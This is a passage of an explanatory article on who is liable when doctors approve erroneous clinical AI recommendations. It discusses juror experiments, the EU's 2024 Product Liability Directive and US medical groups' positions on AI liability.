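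Among US adults in 2020, going against the AI lowered a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether or not the care was standard, while giving nonstandard care lowered it by 0.68 points. Following the AI therefore protected the doctor more than giving standard care did, even though the AI's advice had harmed the patient in both versions where the doctor followed it.

The 2023 effects were in the same order but much smaller, at 0.42 points for going against the AI and 0.29 for nonstandard care. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication. The pattern did replicate, but the penalty for disagreeing with the AI was about a third as large as in the first study. Attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from how the two studies recruited and excluded participants. The first study excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks,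 and the second kept only 1,202 of 2,291 Americans.

Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting the advice received statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups. Their equivalence test was fairly lenient, allowing a difference of up to half a standard deviation. Among US adults, that was roughly 0.8 points, which is larger than the penalty for rejecting standard advice in the same sample.

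The experiments also leave out much of a trial. Participants heard no competing experts and did not deliberate, and in the later study they were told that causation was not in dispute. Most malpractice claims settle, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. More importantly for sign-off, the story did not include a visible mistake that the doctor should have caught. Jurors who forgave a doctor for trusting a dose recommendation might be less forgiving of one who relied on a kidney test result with a four-year-old date beside it.

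### When both choices carry risk

Doctors worry about being sued whether they follow an AI's recommendation or disagree with it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one psychiatrist said that a colleague who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Others worried about legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's recommendation, for example when a tool flags a suicide risk that the conversation with the patient does not support.

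The family doctor faces the same problem. If the doctor approves the kidney-disease draft, the patient's lawyer can say that the doctor approved it without thinking. If the software had recommended a referral and the doctor had rejected it, the lawyer could show the jury that the software had given the right answer. Lawton and colleagues point out that forming an opinion first does not remove the difficulty, because the doctor still has to choose when that opinion differs from the software's.

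The juror experiments suggest that a doctor who follows conventional AI advice is safest legally, and that one who rejects it loses some protection. This is often a good incentive, since conventional advice is usually sound. But the kidney-disease draft would also have looked conventional, and sign-off exists to catch errors like the one it contained. So a doctor who fears lawsuits has a legal reason to agree with the software, in addition to the psychological tendency to do so.

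Tobia and colleagues point out that a patient who comes to no harm has no grounds to sue. If the doctor is confident that the advice is wrong, rejecting it protects both doctor and patient. A sentence in the record, such as "kidney test is from four years ago, refer for possible bleeding", would also make the decision easier to defend. In their guidance, the medical boards already ask doctors to document when they depart from such advice.

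### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make claims against the developer easier. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, which predate most medical software. Lawton and colleagues explain that under the English law based on those rules, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. The old rules also judge a product as it was when the maker supplied it, which poorly suits software that changes with every update.

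The new Directive expressly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules govern earlier products. Member states have until the same date to write the Directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there may have to wait for that law before relying on the new rules, because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another.

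Several of its rules bear on signed-off errors:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
- The company remains responsible for defects that come from updates under its control.
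- The company cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.
- The company's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm.

The last rule matters most for sign-off. If a defect and a careless approval together delayed the cancer diagnosis, the patient could claim the full amount from the company, which could then try to recover a share from the doctor or hospital under national law. The doctor could still be liable, but the approval would no longer protect the company from the patient's claim.

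The Directive draws its own line between reference and advice. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that wrong advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A maker of medical software might argue that its answers are information too. That argument seems plausible for a stored article but weak for a program that reads a patient's results and writes a plan.

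### What doctors, hospitals and makers want in the United States

Vaidya reported in October 2026 that provider groups want FDA to hold makers responsible for generative AI devices. The groups argue that makers can best evaluate the tools, which is persuasive for errors that appear only across many patients. But FDA decides what a maker must prove and monitor, not who compensates an injured patient, so even if FDA did everything the groups asked, the courts and state law would still decide most malpractice questions.

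The American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework on 29 October that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to act as the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

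Two weeks later, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. In one of the AMA's examples, which is close to the anaemia case, a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs.

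Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If using non-device decision support as intended includes the independent review that the Cures Act assumes, a doctor who skipped the review would lose the protection, and the parties would still argue about whether the doctor spent four minutes or four seconds on it. If it means only using the tool for the right kind of patient, the law would protect doctors who approve drafts without reading them.

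Shielding doctors from liability could also leave patients worse off, because they would lose the claim that is easiest to prove and have only the harder one against the company. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the company could pay, but the patient would still have to prove the defect. The EU's approach is better for patients in this respect because it makes the company easier to sue without protecting the doctor.

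Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But monitoring after sale is the most likely way to find an error that no single doctor can see.

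Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The HeartWise ruling only partly supports this, because the company escaped the negligence claim but still had to answer for its advertising.
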